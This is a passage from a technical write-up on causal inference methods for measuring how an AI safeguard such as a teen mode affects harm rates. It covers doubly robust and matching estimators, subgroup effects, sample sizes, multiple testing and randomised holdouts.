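The proof of double robustness is short. Take the part of the formula that estimates $E[Y(1)]$, and treat the fitted functions as given. Its average error is

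$$E\left[\left(\frac{D}{\hat e(X)} - 1\right)\big(Y(1) - \hat\mu_1(X)\big)\right].$$

Among cases with equal covariates, unconfoundedness makes $D$ unrelated to $Y(1)$, so the average of this product equals the product of the two averages. As *A First Course in Causal Inference* shows, the error becomes

$$E\left[\frac{e(X) - \hat e(X)}{\hat e(X)} \times \big(\mu_1(X) - \hat\mu_1(X)\big)\right].$$

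The first factor is the relative error in the propensity score, and the second is the error in the outcome model. Their product is zero if either error is zero everywhere, and it is usually smaller than either error if both are small.

The invented example of 20,000 accounts illustrates this. If the mode were on for every account, harm would be 4.0% among late-night accounts and 0.5% among the rest, or 2.25% overall. Both models are right about the late-night accounts, but for the rest the outcome model predicts 0.8% and the estimated propensity is 0.3 instead of the true 0.2. Regression gives 2.40%, weighting gives 2.17% and AIPW gives 2.30%, which is the closest of the three to the true 2.25%.

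The product can also be very large, because the estimated propensity is in the denominator. If the estimate for the other accounts were 0.01 instead of 0.3, each of them would count 100 times, and the AIPW estimate of the harm rate would be −0.6%, which is impossible.

### The weights inside bias-corrected matching

Lin, Ding and Han (2021), in *Estimation based on nearest neighbor matching*, show that bias-corrected matching has the same form. For an on-case, the logged harm is $\hat\mu_1(X_i) + R_i$. The corrected fill-in for its missing outcome is $\hat\mu_0(X_i)$ plus the average residual of its $M$ matches. The difference between the two is therefore

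$$\hat\mu_1(X_i) - \hat\mu_0(X_i) + R_i - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j \in J_M(i)} R_j.$$

Off-cases give the same expression with the signs of the residuals reversed. Now add up all the cases. Each residual appears once for the case it belongs to, and then again with weight $1/M$ every time that case serves as a match. If $K_i$ counts those times, the residual's total weight is $\omega_i = 1 + K_i/M$, and the estimate of the average effect is

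$$\hat\tau^{\,\text{bc}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big\{\hat\mu_1(X_i) - \hat\mu_0(X_i) + \big[D_i\,\omega_i - (1-D_i)\,\omega_i\big]R_i\Big\}.$$

The bias-corrected matching estimator is AIPW with $1 + K_i/M$ in place of the inverse propensity score. The analyst does not fit a propensity model, because the matching supplies the weights.

An account's matching weight, $1 + K/M$, approaches its inverse-propensity weight. Where the propensity $e$ is 0.25, there are three off-accounts nearby for every on-account. Each off-account is matched to $M$ on-accounts, so each on-account is used as a match about $3M$ times. Its $K/M$ is therefore about 3 and its weight about 4, which is $1/0.25$. In general, $K/M$ for an on-account approaches $(1-e)/e$, and adding 1 gives $1/e$. For an off-account, $K/M$ approaches $e/(1-e)$, which is one third in this example, so the weight approaches $4/3$, or $1/0.75$.

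For the effect on the on-group, only the off-cases' residuals need weights, and the weight is $K/M$ alone. In the five-account example, the off-accounts' residuals were all zero, so the weights made no difference.

### Why the number of matches has to grow

With a fixed $M$, the weights are right on average but stay noisy however large the log is. For example, in a large log where accounts are scattered at random along one covariate and the propensity is 0.25 throughout, $K$ has mean $3M$ and variance $7.5M$.

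| Matches per case ($M$) | Average weight of an on-account | Standard deviation of the weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 4 | 1.4 |
| 16 | 4 | 0.7 |
| 100 | 4 | 0.3 |

With one match per case, 16% of the on-accounts never serve as a match, so they get a weight of 1 instead of 4. Such errors average out over a large log, and the estimate still converges. But they add variance that more data cannot remove, which is why matching with fixed $M$ is inefficient.

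Lin and colleagues let $M$ grow with the log and prove double robustness in two parts. If the outcome model converges to the truth, the estimate does too, with no condition on $M$. If the outcome model settles on a wrong function, the estimate still converges provided that

$$M \to \infty \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{M \log N}{N} \to 0.$$

The first condition stabilises the weights. The second makes the matches a share of the log that shrinks towards zero, so that they stay close. The covariates must also lie in a bounded region, with densities that neither grow without limit nor fall to zero where matches are needed. In this theorem, these conditions on the densities have the same role as a correct propensity model in AIPW.

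Full efficiency, meaning the lowest large-sample variance possible without assuming a particular form for either model, requires further conditions. In one version of the theorem, $M$ grows in proportion to $N^{2/(2+k)}$, where $k$ is the number of continuous covariates, and the covariate densities change smoothly. The outcome model's error must shrink faster than $N^{-k/(4+2k)}$. This version also uses cross-fitting, which splits the log into a few parts and, for each part, uses models fitted on the others. No case then influences the model that predicts its harm, so a flexible model cannot appear more accurate by fitting the noise in the cases it predicts.

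For a million cases, and ignoring constants, these rates give the following.

| Continuous covariates ($k$) | Matches per case ($M$) | Error in the weights | Outcome model's error must be below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 100 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 20 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.002 |

In each row, the last two figures are errors whose product is about 0.001, the size of the random error in a log of a million cases. With one covariate, matching estimates the weights so well that a rough outcome model is enough. With twenty, the weights are poor, and the result depends almost entirely on the outcome model. The theorem that matching can correct a bad regression applies, with twenty continuous covariates, only to logs far larger than any company has.

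But the extra matches are further away. With four covariates and a million cases, going from one match per case to 100 roughly triples the typical distance, from 0.03 to 0.1. A poor outcome model then leaves more bias uncorrected.

### What happens when both models are slightly wrong

Double robustness gives no guarantee when both models are wrong, which is the usual case. Kang and Schafer tested how much this matters in a simulation loosely modelled on a study of dieting and body-mass index among adolescents. They estimated a mean whose true value was 210, with half of the outcomes missing. Estimating average harm with a safeguard on is the same problem, because the log holds that outcome only for the on-group.

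Four hidden variables determined both the outcome and whether it was missing. The analyst saw only four distorted versions of them, and used these to fit a linear regression and a logistic propensity model. Both models were wrong, but not obviously so. Their predictions correlated at about 0.9 with those of the true models, the regression explained 81% of the variation in one sample, and the usual diagnostic plots looked fine.

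The table gives results over 1,000 simulated samples with both models wrong. Root-mean-square error measures the typical size of errors, with extra weight on large ones.

| Method | Error, samples of 200 | Error, samples of 1,000 | Average bias, samples of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression alone | 3.3 | 1.7 | −0.8 |
| Weighting alone | 8.4 | 12.1 | +5.1 |
| AIPW | 13.0 | 157.2 | −21.0 |
| Regression fitted with inverse-propensity weights | 3.8 | 3.3 | −3.0 |

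When only one of the two models was wrong, AIPW's error in the larger samples was below 2, as expected from the theory. When both were wrong, AIPW did far worse than regression alone, and it got worse with more data. A few cases with tiny estimated propensities got enormous weights, which multiplied the regression's errors. AIPW's median absolute error was also larger, at 5.3 against 1.2 for regression, so a few extreme samples don't fully explain the result. *A First Course in Causal Inference* reports a milder version of the same result from its own simulation and calls the estimator "doubly fragile".

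The paper drew four published comments. Tsiatis and Davidian (2007), in *Comment*, described the dispute as part of a longer one between a "likelihood-oriented" school, which models outcomes, and a "weighting-based" school. Robins, Sued and colleagues (2007), from the weighting-based school, gave the sharpest reply, in *Comment*. They argued that no method is reliable when weights vary so much, and that Robins had warned of this in 2000. In one of their runs of the simulation, a case with an observed outcome had an estimated propensity below 1 in 17,000, so it counted as more than 17,000 cases in a sample of 1,000.

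They also argued that regression had done well by luck. When they treated the missing outcomes as observed and the observed ones as missing, regression did worse than every doubly robust estimator they tried. They also proposed doubly robust estimators that avoid AIPW's very large errors, including some whose estimates always stay within the range of possible values. In the original set-up, with samples of 1,000, three of these had errors between 2.8 and 3.8, far smaller than AIPW's but still larger than regression's 1.7.

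In *Rejoinder*, Kang and Schafer (2007) denied picking a convenient example and said they had expected the doubly robust methods to perform better. They agreed that regression should not be used uncritically. They said it did well because its errors happened to cancel among the missing cases, even though the linear model was visibly wrong there. Another commentator, Zhiqiang Tan, had changed one covariate so that regression fitted the observed outcomes almost perfectly but was still biased for the missing ones. Kang and Schafer's plot of the residuals against the estimated propensity score immediately showed the problem. Adding flexible functions of that score to the regression reduced the error in samples of 1,000 to 1.3.

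That plot is probably the most useful part of the exchange for someone judging a safeguard. If the outcome model is inaccurate mainly for accounts that seldom have the safeguard on, its errors fall where the weights are largest. Robins and colleagues recommend varying both models and the estimator, and reporting how much the estimate changes. I see no good reason for a developer to skip either check.

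### Whether AIPW makes matching unnecessary

If bias-corrected matching is a form of AIPW, an analyst might as well use AIPW directly. Its modern version, double machine learning, fits both the outcome and propensity models with flexible methods such as boosted trees and adds cross-fitting. AIPW can also use a known propensity, which matching ignores. A developer who turned teen mode on for a random 10% of eligible accounts knows the propensity exactly and doesn't need to estimate it from counts of neighbours. If only three of twenty covariates matter, a propensity model that finds those three is more likely to adjust well than a search for neighbours across all twenty.

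One of several answers is that the matching weights, $1 + K_i/M$ over the on-group, always add up to $N$, the number of cases in the log, because every off-case uses exactly $M$ on-cases. Inverse propensity weights from a fitted model need not add up to $N$, so one case in a log of a thousand can count as 17,000. Without the regression correction, a matched estimate of average harm is a weighted average of logged harms and can't be negative. The correction removes that guarantee, but the weights still add up to $N$. Individual weights can still be large when many off-cases share a few distant matches. Kang and Schafer did not test matching, so their simulation doesn't show that it would have avoided the problem.

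Matching can also work without cross-fitting. In a second theorem, Lin and colleagues prove that the ordinary estimator is efficient however slowly $M$ grows, as long as its growth stays within a limit set by the quality of the outcome model. The theorem requires the true average harm to have bounded derivatives up to the third order with four covariates, and up to the eleventh with twenty. The fitted model's derivatives must also be well behaved. Boosted trees predict in steps and have no useful derivatives, so the theorem doesn't cover them. An analyst who wants to use trees as the outcome model therefore needs the cross-fitted version.

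With a single covariate, the second theorem holds without an outcome model. Simple matching is then efficient as long as $M$ grows more slowly than about $N^{1/2}$, which is 1,000 for a million cases.

The same work yields an easy standard error. Each case contributes

$$\hat\psi_i = \hat\mu_1(X_i) - \hat\mu_0(X_i) + \big[D_i\,\omega_i - (1-D_i)\,\omega_i\big]R_i,$$

and the estimate is the average of these contributions. Its variance is approximately the average squared deviation of $\hat\psi_i$ from the estimate, divided by $N$. This takes no second round of matching, and an analyst can average the same contributions over a segment.

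Matching belongs to the same family of estimators as AIPW and performs almost as well when there are few continuous covariates. It also leaves a list of matched accounts that a reviewer can inspect. But this does not show that matching is better than AIPW with a well-chosen propensity model, and AIPW seems the better choice when there are many covariates or the developer knows the assignment probabilities. Running both takes little extra work, and a large gap between their estimates would suggest that the answer depends on the models.

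### Matching on ranks and on the propensity score

The theorems above assume that covariates lie in a bounded region, which is awkward for logs. Most accounts might send 20 messages a day while a few send 5,000, and those few inflate the distance scale so that differences among the other accounts count for little in matching. Cattaneo, Han and Lin (2024), in *On Rosenbaum's Rank-based Matching Estimator*, study a remedy that the statistician Paul Rosenbaum recommended. The analyst replaces each covariate value with its rank in the log, divided by the number of cases, and then matches and fits the outcome models on the ranks.

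Bias-corrected matching on ranks is provably doubly robust, even when the covariates have very heavy tails. It is also efficient if the number of matches $M$ grows with the sample and the outcome functions are smooth. The theory is for continuous covariates and handles discrete ones by matching within each value, so it is less suited to counts with many ties. Ranks can also hide large differences in the tails. Accounts that send 2,000 and 5,000 messages a day may be next to each other in rank, yet differ greatly in risk.

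Matching on the estimated propensity score alone also improves when $M$ grows. He and Han (2023), in *On propensity score matching with a diverging number of matches*, prove that if $M$ grows more slowly than the square root of the number of logged cases, the large-sample variance is strictly smaller than with any fixed $M$. In one of their simulations, with 512 cases and a true effect of 5, the root-mean-square error fell from 0.141 with one match to 0.120 with four and 0.117 with eight. Coverage of the nominal 95% intervals stayed close to 95%.

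This estimator is not doubly robust, however, because it has no outcome model. The proof assumes that the analyst knows the form of the propensity model and only has to estimate its coefficients. The estimator reaches the efficiency bound when the mean and variance of the outcome depend on the covariates only through the propensity score. That is hard to believe for teen mode, since it would mean that two accounts equally likely to be placed in it have the same expected harm and the same variance in harm, however else they differ.

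### What the guarantee takes for granted

Every result here assumes overlap, and in a stronger form than the basic definition. There must be some fixed margin $\eta > 0$ such that

$$\eta < e(x) < 1 - \eta$$

for practically all covariate values. With a margin of 0.01, no case should have to stand for more than 100. A safeguard that is on for a vanishing share of traffic breaks the condition, and Lin and colleagues note that such designs do not fit the double-robustness framework and need separate treatment. A hard threshold, such as a cascade's, breaks it completely. The exchanges on one side take their matches from the few just across the line, those few get huge weights, and the answer depends on extrapolating the outcome model.

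The proof used unconfoundedness to split the average of a product into a product of averages. Without unconfoundedness, AIPW can give a wrong answer even when both models are perfect. Suppose the log of the 20,000 accounts did not record hours of use. Given what it did record, every account would have a propensity of exactly 0.5, and average harm would be exactly 3.3% with teen mode on and 1.8% with it off. Even with both models right, the AIPW estimate would be that teen mode raised harm by 1.5 percentage points, when it had lowered harm by 0.75. Measurement error in hours of use would cause a smaller version of the same problem and would distort both models at once.

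## Estimating the effect in each user segment

A teen mode can lower harm on average while leaving some users no better off, or worse off. Bias-corrected matching can show this with little extra work because it already estimates a difference for every account.

### From matched differences to segment effects

Each account has one recorded outcome and one that the analyst fills in from its matches and corrects with the outcome model. Let $\hat\Delta_i$ be the on-outcome minus the off-outcome for account $i$. A single $\hat\Delta_i$ is mostly noise, but an average over many accounts is informative. If the segments are discrete, such as accounts with and without a linked parent, the estimate for segment $g$ is

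$$\hat\tau_g = \frac{1}{N_g}\sum_{i:\,G_i=g}\hat\Delta_i,$$

where $N_g$ is the number of accounts in the segment. For the effect on the segment's on-accounts, the analyst averages over those accounts alone.

Matching within a segment still has to use every covariate that affects both placement and harm. For example, among accounts with a linked parent, those in teen mode may be more active at night than the others.

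Other segments are positions on a scale, such as the age of the account, and few accounts share exactly the same value. Wu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Matching-Based Nonparametric Estimation of Group Average Treatment Effects*, smooth the differences along the scale:

$$\hat\tau(g) = \frac{\sum_i \kappa\!\left(\frac{G_i-g}{h}\right)\hat\Delta_i}{\sum_i \kappa\!\left(\frac{G_i-g}{h}\right)}.$$

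The function $\kappa$ gives most weight to accounts close to $g$, and the bandwidth $h$ sets how close. With a bandwidth of 30 days, the estimate for 200-day-old accounts comes mainly from accounts between 170 and 230 days old. A wider bandwidth reduces noise but averages over real differences in the effect at different values of $g$.

Wu and colleagues fit the outcome models with cross-fitting and prove that the estimate is doubly robust at every point $g$, under the same conditions on the outcome models and the number of matches $M$ that Lin and colleagues found for the overall average. With $k$ covariates and $M$ growing in proportion to $N^{2/(2+k)}$, the error is of the order

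$$N^{-1/(2+k)}\times\delta \;+\; h^2 \;+\; \frac{1}{\sqrt{Nh}},$$

where $\delta$ is the largest error in the outcome models. The first term comes from imperfect matches, the second from blurring and the third from noise. Without the correction, and with $M$ fixed, the first term would be $N^{-1/k}$.

A bandwidth of about $N^{-1/5}$ balances the last two terms, making each about $N^{-2/5}$. For a million accounts that is 0.004, compared with 0.001 for the overall average, so an estimate at one point on a smooth curve is roughly four times less precise.

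### Results in simulations and among psoriasis patients

Wu and colleagues simulated 2,000 cases with three covariates and used five matches per case. They fitted a linear outcome model, which was always wrong, and a logistic propensity model. The table shows four of their set-ups at one value of the segment variable, where the true effect is 0.32. Each entry is the average bias over the simulated datasets, with the standard deviation in brackets.

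| Method | Good overlap | Extreme scores, wrong propensity model | Extreme scores, right propensity model | Segment variable drives placement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias-corrected matching | −0.01 (0.11) | −0.03 (0.15) | −0.03 (0.14) | −0.09 (0.14) |
| AIPW | 0.00 (0.18) | +0.03 (0.22) | −0.08 (1.74) | −0.01 (0.25) |
| Weighting alone | +0.02 (0.28) | +0.29 (0.33) | −0.09 (2.19) | 0.00 (0.39) |
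| Regression alone | −0.27 (0.12) | −0.29 (0.16) | −0.29 (0.15) | −0.39 (0.14) |

Matching, with or without the bias correction, had a smaller mean squared error than the four competing methods in all nine main set-ups. The results changed little across three distance measures. Confidence intervals from subsampling covered the true effect about 95% of the time.

The correction did not always help. In the last column, it worsened the bias of simple matching from −0.06 to −0.09. With ten matches per case, the corrected bias was −0.11, about a third of the true effect.

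The paper's real-data example compares biologic drugs with conventional treatment for psoriasis in 2,356 patients from a Chinese hospital platform, 708 of whom received biologics. The outcome is whether the severity score improved by at least 75%, and the segment variable is age. Biologics did better overall. Their advantage fell slightly between ages 20 and 30, was stable until 40, dipped to a low near 50, recovered by 60 and then declined. AIPW and regression gave similar curves with wider intervals, while weighting alone showed the advantage growing in old age, which Wu and colleagues consider unreasonable. There was no randomised trial to check the curves against, and the intervals apply to one age at a time, so the dip near 50 may well be noise.

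### How robust the estimator is to extreme propensity scores

Wu and colleagues describe their estimator as robust to extreme propensity scores because it never divides by an estimated score. Yet its large-sample variance at $g$ is proportional to

$$E\left[\frac{\sigma_1^2(X)}{e(X)} + \frac{\sigma_0^2(X)}{1-e(X)} + \big(\tau(X)-\tau(g)\big)^2 \,\middle|\, G=g\right],$$

where $\sigma_1^2$ and $\sigma_0^2$ are the variances of harm with the safeguard on and off, and $\tau(X)$ is the average effect at covariates $X$. AIPW has the same variance when both its models are right. Where the propensity is 0.01, the first term is 100 times the noise variance under either method. In a very large log, then, matching has no special protection, because its weights converge to the inverse propensities.

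In a smaller log, matching does protect against unstable estimates. In the third column of the table, the standard deviation is 1.74 for AIPW and 0.14 for matching. AIPW varies more because it divides by the propensity scores, some of which the model correctly puts near zero.

Matching avoids this by accepting distant matches. The smallest true propensities in the simulation were about one in ten million, so 2,000 cases could not include a comparable treated one. The distant matches caused little bias because their errors cancelled. The covariate behind the extreme propensities is symmetric around zero and affects placement only through its square, while the outcome rises on one side of zero and falls on the other. With a risk score, the errors would not cancel in this way. If the riskiest accounts nearly always have teen mode on, their matches are all less risky, so the errors all go in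 the same direction. Wu and colleagues assume overlap and make no claim about cases where it fails.

Matching also beat AIPW in the first column, where no score was extreme. The linear outcome model missed a cubic term. The resulting error is nearly the same for a case and its match, so it cancels in matching but remains as noise in AIPW. By a rough calculation that assumes a noise variance of 1, the missing term would raise AIPW's standard deviation by about 60%, close to the gap in the table. A better outcome model would probably remove most of matching's advantage in this column.

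### How accurate the outcome model has to be

For the confidence intervals to be valid, the outcome model's error has to shrink faster than $N^{-k/(4+2k)}h^{-1/2}$. With the bandwidth at $N^{-1/5}$, this is

$$N^{-\left(\frac{k}{4+2k}-\frac{1}{10}\right)}.$$

The required rate is only $N^{-1/15}$ for one covariate, but it reaches $N^{-19/60}$ for ten and approaches $N^{-2/5}$ as more are added. Any rate faster than $N^{-1/3}$ is enough for up to ten covariates, as Wu and colleagues point out, but flexible regressions rarely converge that fast. If we know only that harm varies smoothly enough to have two bounded derivatives, no regression can guarantee a rate faster than about $N^{-2/(4+k)}$. The table compares the required rate with this best guaranteed rate for a million accounts, ignoring constants.

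| Continuous covariates ($k$) | Error must be below | Best guaranteed error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.004 |
| 4 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| 20 | 0.007 | 0.3 |

With more than four covariates, the intervals are trustworthy only if the analyst has chosen the right formula for harm, or if harm depends on the covariates in a simple way, for instance because only a few of them matter. At this bandwidth, AIPW needs each of its two models to converge at a rate of about $N^{-1/5}$, however many covariates there are. Matching and AIPW need the same accuracy from the outcome model when there are exactly three covariates, as in the simulations. With more than three, matching needs a more accurate outcome model than AIPW does.

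### Why matching on the propensity score alone fails

Matching on the propensity score alone can give a valid estimate of the overall average effect but wrong estimates for individual segments. In the following invented example, half the accounts have a linked parent and every account has a propensity score of 0.5.

| | Parent linked | No parent linked |
|---|---|---|
| Harm per 1,000 with the mode on | 4 | 10 |
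| Harm per 1,000 with the mode off | 6 | 10 |
| True effect | −2 | 0 |
| Estimated effect on on-accounts, matching on the score alone | −4 | +2 |

All scores are equal, so each account with the mode on is matched to accounts from both segments, whose combined mean harm with the mode off is 8. The segment estimates are $4-8=-4$ and $10-8=+2$. Their average, −1, is the correct overall effect. But a developer would conclude from the +2 that teen mode harms teenagers without a linked parent, when it has no effect on them. The proof by Wu and colleagues covers a slightly different calculation, which averages the effect at each score over a segment. Here it would give −1 for both segments.

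The repair is to match on the segment variable as well as the score. Cases that agree on both are comparable, so

$$\tau_g = E\big[\,E[Y\mid D=1,e(X),G] - E[Y\mid D=0,e(X),G]\;\big|\;G=g\,\big].$$

With exact matching on the parent link, the estimates become $4-6=-2$ and $10-10=0$.

The error comes from assigning each matched pair to the segment of its on-account, when the off-account may belong to another. *Subgroup Balancing Propensity Score* (2017) shows that the true propensity score balances covariates within subgroups too, and in the example, comparing all linked on-accounts with all linked off-accounts gives −2. An estimated score, however, can balance the covariates in the whole log without balancing them in each segment. *Propensity Score Methods in Health Technology Assessment* reports that medical studies often split an already matched sample by subgroup, which breaks up the matched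 sets. It recommends matching again within each subgroup or adjusting for the covariates in the outcome model.

### Matching within a segment or across all traffic

When an analyst matches on the full set of covariates, an account can still be matched to one in another segment if the two are similar on the other covariates. For discrete segments it is usually better to match only within the segment, since the segment may affect harm in ways that the other covariates do not capture. However, this leaves fewer accounts to choose from, so matches are less close. With four continuous covariates, going from a million accounts to a segment of 10,000 spread over the same range increases the typical distance to the nearest neighbour from 0.03 to about 0.1.

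Even when matches are restricted to a segment, an analyst can fit the outcome model to the whole log, with terms that let the effect of each covariate differ by segment, and then use it to correct those matches. If the segment is a range on a continuous scale, such as risk scores above 0.8, the cutoff is arbitrary, so the analyst can match an account at 0.81 to one at 0.79.

*How to perform prespecified subgroup analyses when using propensity score methods* (Chatelet, Verillaud and Chevret, 2023) studied the same choice for propensity models, using 3,000 simulated patients. A quarter of them belonged to a subset in which 80% received the treatment, compared with 40% of the other patients. A single propensity model for everyone did about as well as a separate model for each subset, but only if it let the covariates' influence on treatment differ between subsets. Otherwise, the estimate for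 the smaller subset was badly biased. Matching was also biased when each comparison patient could be matched only once, because some treated patients then had no match and were excluded.

Whichever method the analyst chooses, they have to repeat the checks in every segment. *Propensity Score Weighting for Causal Subgroup Analysis* (2020) shows that similar covariate means in the whole sample do not limit the bias in a subgroup. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) warns that overlap can also be adequate overall but fail inside a subgroup. In an extreme case, once ChatGPT's rollout of teen mode is complete, almost no users who state an age from 13 to 17 have it off, so no method can estimate its effect in that segment from the logs without extrapolating.

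### Machine-learning alternatives

The main alternative, described in *Simultaneous Inference for Best Linear Predictor of the Conditional Average Treatment Effect* (Chernozhukov and Semenova, 2017), is to compute each case's AIPW contribution with cross-fitted machine-learning models, then regress the contributions on the segment variables by ordinary least squares. The coefficients estimate the average effect in each segment if the regression has one yes/no variable per segment, while polynomial terms give a curve showing how the effect varies with a continuous variable.

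The first-stage models can be random forests or neural networks, as long as their typical error shrinks slightly faster than $N^{-1/4}$. The method also gives a confidence band for the whole curve at once, which a reader needs to judge a dip like the one in the psoriasis study. But if the chosen terms are too simple to fit the true curve, the band describes only the best approximation with those terms.

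*Detecting and Mitigating Group Bias in Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2026) shows that averaging a model's predicted effects for the accounts in a segment does not in general give the segment's causal effect. Adding segment indicators, training a model for each segment or using more data does not necessarily fix this. AIPW and bias-corrected matching are less prone to this error because they add back each case's residual, so the logged outcomes help correct the estimate when the model is consistently wrong about a segment.

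Machine learning can also search for segments nobody thought of in advance. *Machine learning in the social and health sciences* (2021) recommends treating such findings as hypotheses and verifying them in another population. *Learning and Testing Sub-groups with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2020) describes a two-study version in which the first study is used to propose subgroups and the second to test them as prior hypotheses. A developer could search September's logs and test the resulting segments on different accounts in October.

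Finding that a safeguard has a larger effect in one segment doesn't explain why. *Estimating Causal Moderation Effects with Randomized Treatments and Non-Randomized Moderators* (2017) separates finding where a programme works best, which is enough for targeting it, from knowing why. If teen mode does more for accounts with a linked parent, persuading more parents to link accounts might not make the mode more effective, because families that already link accounts may differ in other ways.

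### Sample sizes for rare harm

Serious harm is rare, and dividing the log into segments makes it harder to detect a change. For a randomised comparison of two equal groups, with 80% power and a two-sided 5% test, the number of cases needed in each group is about

$$n = (1.96+0.84)^2\;\frac{p_{\text{off}}(1-p_{\text{off}})+p_{\text{on}}(1-p_{\text{on}})}{(p_{\text{off}}-p_{\text{on}})^2},$$

where $p_{\text{off}}$ and $p_{\text{on}}$ are the harm rates.

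| Harm per 1,000, off | Harm per 1,000, on | Cases needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 4,700 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 47,000 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 1,500,000 |

To detect a halving from 1 to 0.5 per 1,000, each segment needs about 47,000 cases with the safeguard on and 47,000 with it off. Even then, there would be only roughly 24 harmful cases with it on and 47 with it off. Twenty segments would need nearly 1.9 million cases. Detecting a difference of 0.5 per 1,000 between the safeguard's effects in two segments takes about twice as many cases in each segment, because the noise in both estimates adds up.

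These figures assume random assignment, and an analysis of logged data needs more cases. Liu, Yang and Li (2025), in *Sample size and power calculations for causal inference in observational studies*, calculate the increase for a weighting estimator. In their simulated example with equal groups, a randomised study needed 645 cases in total. The number rose to 993 with poor overlap and to 1,617 when overlap was close to the level they call very poor. With the sample size from the standard formula, a study at that lowest level of overlap would have had about 40% power instead of 80%.

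For the effect on the treated group, the number of cases needed rose more steeply, from 630 to 2,407. If the same ratio held for rare harm, the 47,000 would become about 180,000. Estimating the effect only for cases that could plausibly have been in either group kept the number needed to 918, but a developer would then learn less about the accounts that almost always have the safeguard on.

### Testing many segments

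If a safeguard has no effect anywhere and a developer runs 20 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false finding is

$$1-0.95^{20} = 0.64.$$

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so with 20 segments each p-value has to be below 0.25%. This keeps the chance of any false finding below 5%, even if the segments share matches and their estimates are correlated. It also raises the number of cases needed in the example from 47,000 to about 90,000 per group. Holm's version, which is never less powerful, compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19 and so on, and stops at the first that fails.

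The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict and limits only the expected share of false findings among those reported. It ranks the 20 p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one no larger than its rank times 0.05/20, and reports that one and all the smaller ones. This suits a developer screening for segments to study further, but is less suitable for a public claim that a safeguard protects a particular group.

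All three methods require the analyst to know how many tests were run, and that number is unclear if the analyst tried several age bands and kept the most striking one. The analyst can fix the number by writing down a few segments, with their exact boundaries and the measure of harm, before looking at any outcomes. With three such segments, each has to pass at the 1.7% significance level. The report can include anything found later, labelled as exploratory.

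### When the segment label is a prediction

A developer usually wants to know whether teen mode protected teenagers, but the log may only record which accounts a model predicted to belong to teenagers. Lan, Kallus and Chou (2026), in *Treatment Effect Modification by Latent Classes*, show what a comparison by predicted label estimates in a randomised test. For accounts with predicted label $\ell$ it is

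$$\sum_s P(\text{true class } s \mid \text{predicted } \ell)\,\tau_s,$$

provided that the effect $\tau_s$ is the same for all members of a class, whatever else is recorded about them. The result is a mixture of the true effects, weighted by who is actually in the predicted group.

Labelling errors can badly distort the estimated effect in a segment. Suppose 10% of accounts belong to teenagers, and a model correctly labels 90% of teenagers and 90% of adults. Of every 1,000 accounts, it labels 90 teenagers and 90 adults as teenagers, so only half of the predicted teenagers are teenagers. If the safeguard lowers harm by 1 per 1,000 among teenagers and raises it by 0.5 per 1,000 among adults, the estimated reduction among predicted teenagers is 0.25 per 1,000, a quarter of the true reduction among teenagers.

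More data make the estimate more precise but don't bring it closer to the effect on teenagers. Lan and colleagues simulated randomised tests with 50,000 people in three equally common classes, whose true effects were −1, 0 and 1. Even when 95% of the labels were right, nominal 95% intervals contained the true class effect only about 32% of the time. That is about a third of 95%, as one would expect if the intervals nearly always missed the two non-zero effects and covered the zero effect only because errors from the other two classes cancelled. Weighting people by their predicted class probabilities instead of assigning each person to one class gave larger errors.

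Their repair uses the probabilities differently. If $q$ is the probability that an account belongs to a teenager, the average effect among accounts with that probability is

$$q\,\tau_{\text{teen}} + (1-q)\,\tau_{\text{adult}}.$$

This is a straight line in $q$. An analyst can fit it to the experiment's results and read off the effect on teenagers at $q=1$ and on adults at $q=0$. In the simulation with 95% accurate labels, fitting the line reduced the typical error from 0.063 to 0.016, and the intervals' coverage was close to correct. The method needs accurate probabilities that vary enough between accounts. Lan and colleagues, who work at Netflix or with it, applied the method to a randomised test of recommendations on about 24 million users.

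The paper leaves logged data, which are harder, to future work. In logged data, an account's true class may affect whether the safeguard is on, even among accounts with the same recorded history. For example, adults placed in ChatGPT's teen mode by mistake can leave by verifying their age. Among accounts that all had a predicted probability of 0.6, those still in teen mode will therefore include a larger share of teenagers than those outside it, and the straight-line relationship no longer holds. Until a developer can verify ages for a sample of accounts in both groups, such an estimate is accurately described as the effect on accounts predicted to belong to teenagers.

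## The case for a designed comparison: holdouts, thresholds and staged rollouts

Matching, regression and AIPW all rely on unconfoundedness, so a hidden difference between the groups can bias all three. Some researchers therefore care more about how the safeguard was assigned than about which estimator an analyst uses. A developer decides which cases get the safeguard, so it can assign them at random or by a rule that an analyst can adjust for.

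*Evaluation in Online Safety* (2024), a discussion paper from the British communications regulator Ofcom, reviewed research on how well platforms' measures reduce hate speech. The paper, which does not represent Ofcom's settled position, found the most convincing evidence in field experiments and in two substitutes for them. Difference-in-differences compares changes over time among moderated users with those among users the platform did not moderate. Regression discontinuity compares posts just above and just below the score at which a platform steps in. The paper did not include matching on covariates alone among these methods. According to Ofcom, the main obstacle for outside researchers is that they rarely have an unaffected control group and can't create one without the platform's help. A developer studying its own safeguard can create that group itself.

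### Random holdouts

For a safeguard that responds to a trigger, such as a risk score or a predicted age, a holdout has three steps:

1. The trigger runs on all traffic, and the log records every account it picks out.
2. The first time it picks out an account, a random draw decides whether the safeguard will act on that account during the test.
3. At the end, the analyst compares average harm between the accounts drawn for the safeguard and those drawn for the holdout, whatever happened to them in between.

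Accounts that set off the trigger are riskier than the rest, but randomly assigning them to teen mode or the holdout after the trigger makes the two groups equally risky on average. Comparing accounts by their original assignment preserves that balance. Dropping adults who left teen mode by verifying their age would upset it, because only the group assigned to teen mode would lose adults.

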